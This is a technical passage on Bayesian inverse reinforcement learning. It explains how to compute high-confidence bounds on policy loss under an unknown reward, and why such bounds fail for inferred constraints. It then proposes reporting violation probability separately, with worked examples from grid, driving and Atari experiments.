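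These simulated runs could also serve as the bad group in a ranking method. In the three-route example, ranking the expert's long route above the two more rewarding ones was about as informative as the demonstration itself. The random behaviour that Brown and colleagues ranked below optimal demonstrations would be much less useful for inferring constraints, because it usually earns little nominal reward, which already explains its lower rank.

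The approach depends on a known reward, a nearly optimal expert and a model that is accurate beyond the demonstrations. If the expert overlooked a better safe path, the method would mark part of that path as forbidden. It also cannot learn whether cell z is forbidden, because no path through z earns more than the expert's path. An evaluator, however, could label a single recorded run through z as unsafe.

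## Computing a high-confidence bound on policy loss under an unknown reward

Samples from a posterior over rewards can show how badly a policy might perform. The policy has a different loss under each sampled reward, and a high quantile of these losses is a cautious estimate of the policy's true loss. Brown and Niekum turned this idea into a procedure that also accounts for the limited number of samples. Their procedure is for problems with an unknown reward and no constraints.

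### The procedure

The policy loss of $\pi$ under a reward $R$ is $V_R^* - V_R^\pi$, where $V_R^*$ is the value of the best policy for $R$. The policy can come from anywhere, including a different task or a programmer's guess. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw $N$ rewards from the posterior, using a version of PolicyWalk.
2. For each sampled reward $R_i$, find the best policy and compute the loss $Z_i = V_{R_i}^* - V_{R_i}^\pi$.
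3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest, giving $Y_1 \le Y_2 \le \dots \le Y_N$.
4. Return $Y_k$, where

$$k = \left\lceil Nq + z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{Nq(1-q)} - \tfrac{1}{2} \right\rceil$$

Here $q$ is the quantile of interest, $1-\delta$ is the desired confidence, and $z_{1-\delta}$ is the $1-\delta$ quantile of the standard normal distribution (1.645 for 95% confidence).

The 0.95 Value-at-Risk is the loss that 95% of the posterior does not exceed. With 1,000 samples, the obvious estimate is the 950th value, but by chance this falls below the true quantile about half the time. To correct for this, note that each sample has a 0.95 probability of falling below the true quantile. The number of samples below it therefore follows a binomial distribution, with a mean of 950 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.95 \times 0.05} = 6.89$. The value $Y_k$ is a valid upper bound whenever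 fewer than $k$ samples lie below the quantile. Approximating the binomial with a normal distribution gives

$$k = \lceil 950 + 1.645 \times 6.89 - 0.5 \rceil = \lceil 960.8 \rceil = 961$$

An exact binomial calculation gives 94.0% confidence for the 961st value and 95.7% for the 962nd, so the approximation is off by one place. With fewer than 59 samples, even the largest loss is not a 95% confidence bound on the 0.95 quantile.

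The quantile expresses uncertainty about the reward, which shrinks as the expert provides more demonstrations. The confidence level accounts for the error from using a finite number of samples, which shrinks with more computation. With 100,000 samples, the index is 95,113, barely above 95,000, which corresponds to the 95% quantile.

Some methods provide only a guarantee against sampling error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains separate models of how helpful and how harmful a response is. It releases a trained system only if the system passes a safety test on held-out data with high confidence. This approach needs no posterior, but it relies on a single learned model to define harm, and the test does not account for uncertainty about that model.

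### Fixing the scale of the reward

Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the optimal policy unchanged but makes the loss 100 times larger. Without a fixed scale, the bound could be any positive number. Requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1 fixes the scale, and Brown and Niekum adapt the sampler so that every proposal satisfies this requirement.

In the three-route example, suppose the reward is unknown, the true weights are (10, 9, 8), and the policy always takes the long route. The raw loss is 10 − 8 = 2. Dividing the weights by their sum, 27, gives a normalised loss of 0.074. Weights of (1000, 900, 800) would give the same normalised loss.

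Normalisation does not remove every ambiguity. Each run uses exactly one route, so subtracting 8 from all three weights does not change how the policies rank. But the new weights, (2, 1, 0), sum to 3, and the normalised loss rises to 0.667, nine times its previous value. A bound is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the largest possible loss in the same task.

### Correlated samples

The formula for $k$ assumes independent samples, but neighbouring samples in an MCMC chain are similar. So Brown and Niekum ran the chain for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th reward after that. This leaves 495 samples, and the 478th smallest policy loss among them bounds the 0.95 quantile.

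Keeping only some of the samples reduces correlation but does not guarantee independence. If 1,000 correlated samples carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the formula would give the 99th value out of 100, which corresponds to about the 990th out of 1,000 instead of the 961st. If the chain is stuck near one explanation of the demonstrations, no choice of index helps.

Brown and Niekum found that very frequent state-action pairs in the demonstrations could distort the likelihood, so they also removed repeated pairs, which discards some evidence.

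### Results on random grids

The main experiments used 200 random 9-by-9 grids. Each cell had one of eight features, and the true weights were drawn at random. Moves went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. The demonstrations were optimal and 100 steps long.

Brown and Niekum compared their bound with one derived from a 2008 result by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire. That result uses a Hoeffding-style inequality, which limits how far an average over the demonstrations can be from the expert's true average. It needs no prior and holds for any reward. Brown and Niekum applied both bounds to a policy from an older algorithm that tries to match the expert's feature counts.

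| Demonstrations | 0.95 Value-at-Risk | 0.99 Value-at-Risk | Hoeffding-style bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 143 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 64 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 48 |

The 0.95 bound was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of trials, and the other two bounds were at least as large in every trial. The Hoeffding-style bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

With normalised weights and one feature per cell, the rewards of any two cells in these grids differ by at most 1. The discount factor is 0.9, so no policy can lose more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The Hoeffding-style bounds of 143, 64 and 48 are therefore uninformative, and they would fall below 10 only after about 200 demonstrations. The 0.95 Value-at-Risk bound is below 1 after a single demonstration.

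These conditions favoured the Bayesian method. The true rewards came from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior, and the expert was nearly perfect, as the method assumed. The 98% accuracy shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold.

In a separate test, Brown and Niekum took the optimal policy and changed its action in up to 64 of the 81 cells. With one demonstration, most of the bounds became less accurate as the policy got worse, but the 0.99 bound stayed accurate. With nine demonstrations, accuracy stayed above 95% even with 64 wrong actions.

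### Ranking three drivers

Brown and Niekum also applied the bound to a simulated highway with three lanes and an off-road strip on either side. The reward had six features, one for each lane and off-road strip and one for collisions. The only demonstration was 100 steps of safe driving with random lane changes.

For comparison, they used a worst-case bound, which assumes whichever normalised reward makes the policy look worst:

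$$\max_{\|w\|_1 = 1} w^\top\big(\hat\mu_E - \mu(\pi)\big) = \|\hat\mu_E - \mu(\pi)\|_\infty$$

Here $\hat\mu_E$ is the expert's feature counts as estimated from the demonstration. The worst reward puts all its weight on the feature whose count differs most between expert and policy, so the bound equals that difference.

| Policy | Collisions | 0.95 Value-at-Risk | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
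| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The Value-at-Risk bound ranked the policies correctly. The worst-case bound ranked the safe driver last because that driver spent far more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did. Lane features are active at every step and collisions are relatively rare, so differences in lane use dominated the comparison. The posterior, in contrast, reflected evidence from the demonstrator's choices that collisions matter more than lanes.

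This experiment treats a collision as one of several reward features, although most people would forbid collisions outright. Its weight and the lane weights share a total of 1. The driver who ignores other cars has 13.65 collisions on average, yet its bound of 1.09 is only 0.24 higher than that of the driver who has none. The bounds rank the drivers in the correct order, but you can't tell from the value 1.09 that the car crashes.

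### Experts who make more mistakes than the model expects

The bound can fail when the likelihood overstates the expert's reliability. Brown and Niekum generated demonstrations in which the expert took a random action 20% of the time, then varied the inverse temperature in the likelihood. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds that were tighter than the worst-case bound. At 50, the bounds were even tighter but often fell below the true loss.

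At an inverse temperature of 50, an action worth 0.1 less than the best one is 148 times less likely. At 5, it is only 1.6 times less likely. If the model gives mistakes almost no probability, the inference favors rewards that make each random action look good. The posterior then concentrates narrowly on the wrong rewards, which makes them look certain.

Earlier work on expert demonstrations had used values between 25 and 500, so a value of 50 would not have seemed unusual. Brown and Niekum left choosing the value for a particular expert to future work.

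### Bounding return with Bayesian REX

Computing policy loss requires finding the best policy for every sampled reward, which is impractical for video games. Brown and colleagues therefore used the samples from Bayesian REX to bound the return instead. A policy's return under weights $w$ is $w^\top \Phi_\pi$, where $\Phi_\pi$ holds the policy's expected totals of the 64 learned features.

They estimate $\Phi_\pi$ from 100 runs of the policy. If each row of a matrix $W$ is a sampled weight vector, $W\Phi_\pi$ gives the policy's return under each sampled reward. The 5th percentile of these returns is a lower bound that holds with 95% posterior probability. They fix the scale by giving each weight vector length one. They do not correct the percentile for sampling error, but the correction would be small with nearly 10,000 retained samples.

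A return bound does not show how far a policy is from the best one, so it is mainly useful for comparing policies. The Atari tests compared four stages of an agent trained on the true game score, from A (least trained) to D (most trained), with a policy that did nothing. In some games, an idle player survives until the emulator stops the game after about 100,000 steps. If the learned reward is slightly positive at every step, the idle policy then gets a high predicted return.

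| Game | Policy A | Policy D | Idle policy | Idle policy after extra rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7.9 | 31.5 | −1,557.1 | not tested |
| Breakout | 0.5 | 6.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 |
| Enduro | 48.2 | 192.9 | −31.7 | not tested |
| Seaquest | 10.8 | 25.3 | 842.5 | −578.2 |
| Space Invaders | 20.6 | 63.8 | 3.8 | not tested |

On Beam Rider, the idle policy had the highest average return under the posterior, 102.5 compared with 57.6 for policy D, and only the lower bound revealed the problem. On Seaquest, the bound also failed: it was 33 times higher for the idle policy than for policy D, even though the idle policy scored nothing. Adding a single ranked recording of idle play corrected the order. The original demonstrations probably contained so little inactivity that nearly all the sampled rewards overvalued it, and a quantile cannot reveal an error that the samples share.

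Survival time also distorted the bounds for human play. In Space Invaders, a player who hid behind a barrier and never fired had a bound of 39.0, while one who scored 315 points had a bound of 25.9. Cutting every run to 600 steps put the two in the right order.

Bounds can also be too pessimistic about good policies. On Breakout, a policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401 points but had a bound of −370.2. The best demonstration scored only 32, so the rankings contained no evidence about play at the trained policy's level. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked run from the trained policy and one from the idle policy, the trained policy's bound rose to 289.1.

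Bajgar and colleagues found something similar on their random grids. On their scale from 0 (random) to 100 (optimal), the policy that was optimal under the true reward averaged −4.1 over the worst 10% of the posterior, because it did not specifically avoid states the expert had never visited.

The bound can be misleading for a policy trained on the inferred reward. On Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues compared such a policy with an agent trained on the true score, running each for 2,000 steps. The policy trained on the inferred reward had a higher bound (38.1 compared with 19.5) but a lower true score (649 compared with 2,135). Training favours behaviour with a high inferred reward, even where that reward is mistakenly high, and other samples from the same posterior may contain the same mistake.

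Measures of uncertainty that need less computation did not solve these problems. With dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network to approximate a posterior, the idle policy had a bound of 10,478.5 on Seaquest, compared with 214.2 for policy D. The idle policy scored very poorly on Seaquest with an ensemble of five networks, but on Beam Rider the ensemble gave policy D a lower bound than policy A. Brown and colleagues caution that their own bounds are safe only if the learned features are good, the chain mixes quickly and the rankings are accurate.

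### Deciding when there are enough demonstrations

A bound on policy loss can also tell a robot when to stop asking for help. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express the loss as a fraction of what a random policy would lose:

$$\text{normalised loss} = \frac{V_R^* - V_R^\pi}{V_R^* - V_R^{\text{random}}}$$

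The result is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for a random one. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change the result. In the three-route example, always taking the long route has a normalised loss of 2, whether the weights are (10, 9, 8) or (2, 1, 0). A person can therefore set a meaningful threshold, such as 0.3, without knowing the units of the reward.

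After each demonstration, the robot updates the posterior, finds the best policy for the most probable reward, and bounds the 0.95 quantile of that policy's normalised loss. It stops once the bound is at or below the threshold.

Trinh and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 on grids, a driving task, a lunar lander and a task of guiding a robot around lava. They compared their rule with one that stops when the learned policy has not changed for several demonstrations and one that stops when the policy matches every action in a held-out set. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which reaches 1 if the robot never stops too early and never misses a chance to stop.

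On the grids and the driving task, the Bayesian rule had F1 scores near 1 at every threshold and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. The two rules' F1 scores did not differ significantly. Stopping when the policy stayed unchanged took slightly fewer demonstrations on these tasks but was much less accurate, because several similar demonstrations in a row can leave a bad policy unchanged.

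The rule's accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and its rate of stopping too early stayed below 5% until about 20% were suboptimal.

Eleven people then taught the robot on the grid and driving tasks, with a threshold of 0.3. The Bayesian rule needed demonstrations in 22% of the states on the grid and 25% in the driving task, while the other rules needed between 45% and 69%. Participants rated the Bayesian rule's policies highest on average, but the differences were not significant.

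The robot checks the bound after every demonstration, and sampling error at any check can make it stop too early. If the true quantile stayed just above the threshold for 20 independent checks, and each check had a 5% chance of underestimating it, the robot would have a 64% chance of stopping too early. Drawing more posterior samples would make the underestimates smaller but would not remove this risk.

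Trinh and colleagues also propose stopping when the policy is likely to beat a known baseline by some percentage. They divide the improvement by the baseline's value, which works only if that value is positive. If the baseline's value is −2 and the policy's is −1, the formula gives an improvement of −50%, although the policy is better than the baseline.

Worst-case theory gives much larger estimates of how many demonstrations are needed. Two older Hoeffding-style bounds would require about 1.6 million and 3.7 million demonstrations to guarantee a normalised loss of 0.1 on the same grids. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies a learner that chooses where noisy experts demonstrate. It proves a limit on the expected number of demonstrations needed before some policy has a loss below $\epsilon$ with a chosen posterior probability.

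With 100 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, an inverse temperature of 4, a tolerance of 0.1 and a probability of 90%, the formula gives about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. In experiments on 10-by-10 grids, a variant of the paper's method reached that tolerance and probability within 50 queries, each for a single action. The proof shows that the learner will eventually have enough demonstrations, but a bound computed from the actual posterior is a much better way to tell when it does.

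### Properties the procedure relies on

The loss bound depends on four properties of the reward problem, in addition to a suitable prior and model of the expert:

- Value is linear in the unknown weights. One calculation of a policy's feature counts gives its value under every sampled reward, although finding the best policy for each sample still requires planning.
- The loss is never negative. No policy can have a higher value than $V_R^*$ under the same reward, so a small upper quantile means that the policy is close to optimal under nearly all sampled rewards.
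- The reward has a fixed scale. Normalising the weights or the loss prevents the bound from growing just because the sampler drew larger numbers.
- Small errors in the reward cost little. On the 9-by-9 grids, changing the weights by a total of 0.01 changes any policy's loss by at most 0.1, on a scale that goes up to 10. The sampler therefore only needs to draw rewards close to the true one, and does not have to find it exactly.

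## Computing a bound when the constraint is unknown

The procedure of Brown and Niekum needs only posterior samples and a definition of loss, so one can run it on sampled constraint sets instead of sampled rewards. Let $V_C^*$ be the highest nominal reward that a policy can earn while avoiding a sampled constraint set $C$, and let $V^\pi$ be the nominal reward of the policy being judged. The loss is $V_C^* - V^\pi$, and the bound is a high quantile of the sampled losses. However, the resulting bounds favour policies that break the constraint.

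### Policy loss favours breaking the constraint

In the three-route example, the expert takes the long route once and the constraint is hard. For each route, the table shows the loss from always taking it.

| Constraint set | Posterior | Best permitted reward | Loss of short route | Loss of middle route | Loss of long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.061 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x | 0.182 | 9 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
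| y | 0.081 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x and y | 0.677 | 8 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The middle route's loss is 1 with probability 0.142 and otherwise 0 or −1, so its 0.95 quantile is 1. This is small compared with the 10 that the best route earns, but the middle route is forbidden with probability 0.757. Its average loss is −0.53 because it usually earns more than the optimal policy, but only by breaking a rule that the optimal policy has to obey.

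The quantiles for the short, middle and long routes are 0, 1 and 2, while their probabilities of being forbidden are 0.858, 0.757 and 0. The bound therefore ranks the routes in exactly the wrong order for safety. This happens in every problem with a known nominal reward, because $V^\pi$ is then the same number under every constraint set:

$$\text{quantile}(V_C^* - V^\pi) = \text{quantile}(V_C^*) - V^\pi$$

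The demonstrations affect only the first term, which is the same for every policy, so the policy that earns the most nominal reward and ignores the constraint always has the lowest bound. More demonstrations do not help, because even once the posterior is nearly certain that both x and y are forbidden, the three bounds become −2, −1 and 0, in the same order as before. Replacing negative losses with zero does not help either, since the middle route would still have a bound of 1 and the long route a bound of 2.

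When the reward is unknown, loss cannot be negative because the optimal policy and the policy being evaluated have the same behaviours available. An unknown constraint rules out some behaviours for the optimal policy but not for the evaluated one, so loss can be negative.

### Adding a penalty

Subtracting a penalty $w$ from the reward for each violation makes the loss non-negative again, because every policy is then judged by the same ordinary reward. If $w$ is at least 2, the middle route's loss is 1 when nothing is forbidden, 0 when only x is, $1 + w$ when only y is, and $w - 1$ when both are. The largest of these losses, $1 + w$, has a probability of 0.081, which is more than 0.05, so it is the 0.95 quantile. The bound is therefore 6 for a penalty of 5 and 101 for a penalty of 100.

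Demonstrations from a careful expert do not determine the size of the penalty, so the prior has to. With a flat prior on penalties between 0 and 20, the middle route's 0.95 quantile is 18.0. If the prior extends to 100, the same demonstration gives a quantile of 92.7.

The penalty also doesn't rank the routes by risk. The short route's quantile is $w - 1$, which is 2 lower than the middle route's for any large penalty, even though the short route is more likely to be forbidden. A quantile doesn't reflect how much probability lies above it, so once a policy's violation probability is well over 5%, making the policy riskier doesn't necessarily raise the bound.

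Dividing by the loss of a random policy, as Trinh and colleagues did for rewards, removes much of the dependence on the penalty. If the random policy picks each route a third of the time, the middle route's normalised quantile is 2.25 for a penalty of 5 and 2.94 for a penalty of 100, and it approaches 3 as the penalty grows. In this limit, the normalised loss is the ratio of the two policies' violation rates. A threshold of 0.3, which is reasonable for rewards, would accept a policy that breaks the rule almost a third as often as the random policy does. If random behaviour nearly always ends in a violation, the accepted policy could break the rule in almost 30% of runs.

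### Treating every violation as an infinite loss

An infinite loss avoids choosing a penalty and reflects the idea that no amount of reward justifies breaking a hard constraint. Let $v$ be the probability that the policy violates the constraint. The probability that its loss is at most some finite number $q$ is then

$$P(\text{loss} \le q) = (1 - v)\,P(V_C^* - V^\pi \le q \mid \text{policy is allowed})$$

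The right-hand side can reach 0.95 only if $v$ is at most 0.05. If $v$ is higher, the 0.95 quantile is infinite. The middle route has an infinite bound, but so would a route with a violation probability of 0.06, so the bound now only tests whether the violation probability is within the tolerance.

When a policy passes, its finite bound is hard to interpret because it depends on both the violation probability $v$ and the reward lost. If $v$ is 0, the bound is the ordinary 0.95 quantile of the loss. If $v$ is 0.04, the bound is the 0.95/0.96 ≈ 0.99 quantile among the constraint sets that allow the policy. Two policies that lose the same reward wherever they are allowed can therefore have different bounds, and a reader cannot tell why from the bounds alone.

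### Reporting violation probability and lost reward separately

These failures all come from combining two quantities that have no common unit. It is better to report them separately. The violation probability is an average over the posterior and over the randomness of a run:

$$v(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{C \sim P(C \mid D)}\big[P(\text{a run of } \pi \text{ enters } C)\big]$$

The other number is the reward lost given that the policy is allowed. It is the mean or a high quantile of $V_C^* - V^\pi$ over the sampled constraint sets that allow the policy. In a deterministic problem this loss is never negative, because the optimal policy is the best of all the allowed policies, including this one.

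| Route | Violation probability | Mean loss if allowed | 0.95 quantile of loss if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.858 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.757 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Long | 0 | 0.47 | 2 |

The short route would again look best from the loss columns alone, because each policy's loss is conditioned on that policy being allowed, and the short route is the best one whenever it is open. The violation probability therefore has to come first, and the loss is useful for comparing policies that are already safe enough.

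If any move can end in an unintended cell, nearly every policy has some chance of entering a forbidden one, so "allowed" can't mean that a policy never does. One solution is to call a policy allowed under $C$ if it enters $C$ in at most, say, 1% of runs. The optimal policy that defines $V_C^*$ must then be held to the same 1% limit, because the loss could become negative again if that policy had to meet a stricter one.

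The tolerance should apply to whole runs. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* instead limits the chance of entering a forbidden state at each step. It infers that limit from the largest risk the expert accepted, and raises it where a neighbouring state offers no safer action. In its test grid, a move slips 10% of the time and goes in one of the seven other directions, so a step alongside a forbidden cell has a 1.4% chance of entering it. That is far below the test's 25% limit, but over fifty such steps, the chance of at least one violation is 51%.

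Two policies with the same violation probability, averaged over both the posterior and the runs, can also carry different risks in deployment. Suppose one policy always enters a cell that has a 0.05 probability of being forbidden, and in 5% of its runs another policy enters a cell that is certainly forbidden. Both have a violation probability of 0.05. Over 100 runs, the first policy has a 5% chance of violating the constraint every time and otherwise never violates it, while the second has a 99.4% chance of at least one violation. If a policy will run many times, the violation probability should cover the whole deployment, or the report should show how the risk varies across sampled constraint sets.

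### Violation probability depends on how cells vary together

Expected return is easy to compute when the reward is uncertain. A policy's value is $w^\top \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the vector of its feature counts, so the value's posterior mean is $\mathbb{E}[w]^\top \mu(\pi)$. This depends only on the mean of each weight, so correlations between the weights don't affect it.

Violation is different because one forbidden cell is enough. Let $c_i$ be 1 if cell $i$ is forbidden and 0 otherwise. A path through $n$ different cells breaks the constraint with probability

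$$1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - c_i)\right]$$

For two cells, this is $\mathbb{E}[c_1] + \mathbb{E}[c_2] - \mathbb{E}[c_1 c_2]$. The last term is the probability that both are forbidden, which cannot be computed from the separate probabilities alone. Longer paths add terms for every group of three cells, four cells and so on.

Suppose a path crosses 20 cells, each forbidden with probability 0.05.

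| How the cells vary together | Expected forbidden cells on the path | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| All forbidden or all open | 1 | 0.05 |
| Independent | 1 | 0.64 |
| Exactly one is forbidden | 1 | 1 |

A map that coloured each cell by its probability would look the same in all three cases. It would show only that the path's violation probability is at least 0.05, the largest cell probability, and at most 1, the sum of the cell probabilities. Both extremes occur in the table, so the map cannot give tighter bounds.

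Knowing the correlation between every pair of cells would still not be enough to compute the probability that a path breaks the constraint. For example, three cells could each be forbidden with probability 0.5, with every pair independent. A path through them breaks the constraint with probability 0.875 if all three cells are independent, 0.75 if the number of forbidden cells is always even, and 1 if that number is always odd.

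Posteriors from demonstrations contain both strong negative and strong positive dependence. If the expert avoided a shortcut through p and q, forbidding either one is enough to explain why, so assuming independence makes the shortcut look safer than it is. The cells of a wall tend to be forbidden together, so assuming independence makes a path through them look more dangerous than it is.

The most probable constraint set, one of the estimates Liu and colleagues describe, omits all uncertainty about the constraints. With a 10% prior on each cell in the three-route example, that set is empty, so every route appears safe even though the short route's violation probability is 0.290.

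Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017) encountered the same problem in *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty*, where a robot detects obstacles with noisy sensors. In their example, a fair coin flip determines the position of a square obstacle. If the two possible positions do not overlap, no point has more than a 0.5 probability of being occupied, but a path through both positions is certain to hit the obstacle.

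In robot navigation, the probability of a collision can be bounded using regions called shadows. An $\epsilon$-shadow contains the whole obstacle with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$, so a robot that stays outside it hits the obstacle with probability at most $\epsilon$, however far it travels and however close to the shadow it comes. For constraint inference, the equivalent is a region that contains the entire forbidden set in, for example, 95% of the posterior. If a path crosses 20 cells that are all forbidden in 5% of the posterior and all open in the rest, its bound is 0.05, because the whole forbidden set lies outside the path in the other 95%. The cells' individual probabilities would not be enough to justify that bound.

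### An upper bound from expected visits

The joint distribution is inconvenient for planning because the risk added by the next step depends on where the agent has already been. If the 20 cells are either all forbidden or all open, entering the first one adds a risk of 0.05 and entering the rest adds nothing. Standard planning methods would therefore have to keep track of every cell visited so far.

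Counting visits gives a simpler upper bound. If a run enters $C$ at all, it spends at least one step there, so

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{run enters } C] \le \sum_t \mathbf{1}[s_t \in C]$$

Taking the average over runs and over the posterior gives

$$v(\pi) \le \sum_s p(s)\, N^\pi(s)$$

where $p(s)$ is the posterior probability that state $s$ is forbidden and $N^\pi(s)$ is the expected number of visits to it. The product form requires that the policy does not react to the constraint while it is running. If a robot has a bump sensor and turns back after a collision, its path depends on $C$ and the two factors are no longer separate.

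Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the inequality for a known set of unsafe states. They describe the problem with the exact probability as quite challenging to solve directly, and note that most earlier work relies on approximations or assumptions. The bound on expected visits has the same form as expected return, with $p(s)$ in place of a reward, so computing it requires only the separate probabilities and a policy's visit counts. *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020) says earlier methods constrained the bound instead of the true probability because of this similarity. It also found that the resulting policies can be much safer than required, which usually lowers their reward.

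The visits must not be discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation that is certain to occur at step 50 would count as only 0.005. For runs of at most $H$ steps, dividing the discounted total by $\gamma^H$ gives a valid but very loose bound.

The bound is loose when forbidden cells cluster. For the 20 cells that are forbidden together, it gives 1 when the true probability is 0.05. It is also loose when an agent stays in one place. Waiting 100 steps in a cell that is forbidden with probability 0.01 gives a bound of 1, although staying longer adds no risk of a first violation. Replacing $N^\pi(s)$ with the probability of ever entering $s$ gives the correct value of 0.01, but that probability is not a simple sum over time steps.

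Counting every unsafe step can also change how an agent behaves after a violation. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) compares a penalty for each unsafe step with a single penalty when a run first becomes unsafe. In a simulation with a known restricted area, the agent with the repeated penalty left the area as quickly as possible after entering it. The agent with the single penalty continued through the area because the run had already failed, and it had a lower average cost. The single penalty gives the better solution if the only aim is to limit the share of runs with a violation, but if a longer stay does more harm, the number of unsafe steps is also worth limiting.

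The bound quickly becomes uninformative when a path crosses unfamiliar cells. Under a uniform prior, a cell the expert had no reason to visit keeps a probability of about 0.5, so any path through two such cells has a bound of 1. With an independent 10% prior, ten unfamiliar cells bring the bound to 1, while the true probability is 0.65.

The bound is nearly exact when violations are rare and independent, as Axelrod and colleagues prove for their shadows. For 20 independent cells, each with a 0.001 probability of violation, the bound is 0.02 and the true value is 0.0198. Control engineers use the same inequality in reverse to divide a total risk limit among individual constraints. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) requires the individual limits to add up to no more than the total. A 5% limit on a path of 20 cells would allow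 an average of 0.25% per cell, so the path through 20 perfectly correlated cells would fail this test even though it meets the 5% limit.

Setting different risk limits for different obstacles can make the bound less conservative. Axelrod and colleagues enlarge the shadow around each obstacle until it almost touches the robot's path, then add up the resulting risks. A distant obstacle gets a large shadow and adds almost no risk. Because the sum is over obstacles instead of cells, it counts each obstacle's risk only once, even on a long path. In one example, the method certified a collision probability below 0.26%.

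### Published bounds based on the joint distribution

Two methods from robot motion planning compute the probability that a whole path satisfies a constraint inferred from demonstrations. Both describe the constraint with a shape or a function, which determines how nearby points vary together.

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, represent the forbidden region as a union of boxes whose edge positions are unknown. They assume that no small change to a demonstration could improve it without breaking a constraint. Their likelihood is 1 for every set of edge positions consistent with this assumption and 0 for the rest. With a uniform prior, the probability that a path is safe is the share of these consistent sets for which the path avoids every box.

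For example, suppose the demonstrations show that an obstacle extends somewhere between 2 and 6 metres out from a wall, with every distance equally likely. A path 5 metres from the wall is safe with probability 0.75, whether it runs alongside the obstacle for one step or twenty. Adding up the 0.25 risk at each of 20 steps would give 5, far above the actual risk of 0.25.

The share of safe edge positions is hard to compute exactly when there are many edges. The method therefore looks for separate box-shaped groups of edge positions for which the path is safe, and adds up only their volumes. This can underestimate the probability of safety but never overestimate it, so every plan the method accepts meets the chosen limit under the posterior. The calculation needs simple dynamics and a prior that is easy to integrate. For harder problems, Chou and colleagues plan with a finite sample of constraints,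 and they note that this does not guarantee the plan meets the limit.

The method was tested on a simulated quadrotor with a payload of unknown weight and an obstacle of unknown size, using a single demonstration. No plan could satisfy every possible constraint and still reach the goal in time. On constraints drawn from the posterior, the method averaged 0.54 violations. A planner that sampled constraints and tried to satisfy all of them averaged 1.30, and one that avoided only areas known to be unsafe averaged 9.10. Because the test constraints came from the posterior, the experiment measures how well the method plans under its own assumptions.

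*Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) removes the need to choose a shape. It models the constraint as an unknown function that is positive in forbidden places, and uses a Gaussian process as the posterior over that function. The function's values at any set of points then have a joint Gaussian distribution. A path is safe if all the values along it are zero or negative, and standard software can compute the probability of this from their means and covariances. The planner repeats the calculation for the whole path each time it considers adding a point.

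A simpler rule that treats each point separately was also tested on a task with a simulated car. Classifying points by the mean of the function wrongly marked forbidden states as safe at a rate of 1.7% and safe states as forbidden at a rate of 0.4%. Adding a safety buffer of two standard deviations reduced the first rate to 0.07% but raised the second to 65%. The planner that used joint probabilities, with a required safety probability of 0.9, still found routes. All five plans shown satisfied the true constraint, and planning took three minutes on average.

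The Gaussian process determines the joint probability from pairwise covariances, so it can't represent three cells that are pairwise independent but always include an odd number of forbidden ones. A more practical limitation is that both methods assume known, deterministic dynamics. The violation probability therefore includes only uncertainty about the constraint, and the calculation would have to be extended to account for random movement.

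*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* attaches a confidence level to each trajectory. It models the share of people who would judge a trajectory safe with a Beta distribution and uses a low quantile of that distribution as the estimate, such as the 10% quantile for 90% confidence. Each demonstration can add at most one count in favour of safety. The highest possible estimate is therefore 0.774 with 8 demonstrations and 0.972 with 80, so more data permits a looser constraint.

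The stated confidence applies to one trajectory at a time, so it is not a bound on violation probability. A policy may produce many trajectories, and the method does not model how errors about them vary together. Training uses only the chosen quantile of the Beta distribution, so the demonstrations do not test the rest of the distribution, and the stated confidence depends on the rule for adding up counts.

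### Estimating the violation probability by sampling

BICRL's samples already contain the joint distribution, because each one is a complete constraint set. Papadimitriou and colleagues proposed using the posterior for robust policy optimisation, and the same samples can estimate a violation probability for any fixed policy:

1. Draw a constraint set from the posterior.
2. Simulate one run of the policy.
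3. Record whether the run enters the constraint set.
4. Repeat, and compute the share of runs with a violation.

This method makes no assumption about how cells vary together, and it allows random movement. It also avoids solving the MDP for each sample, which is necessary only for computing the reward lost. On a small grid, one can replace the simulated run with an exact calculation of the probability that the policy ever reaches the sampled set.

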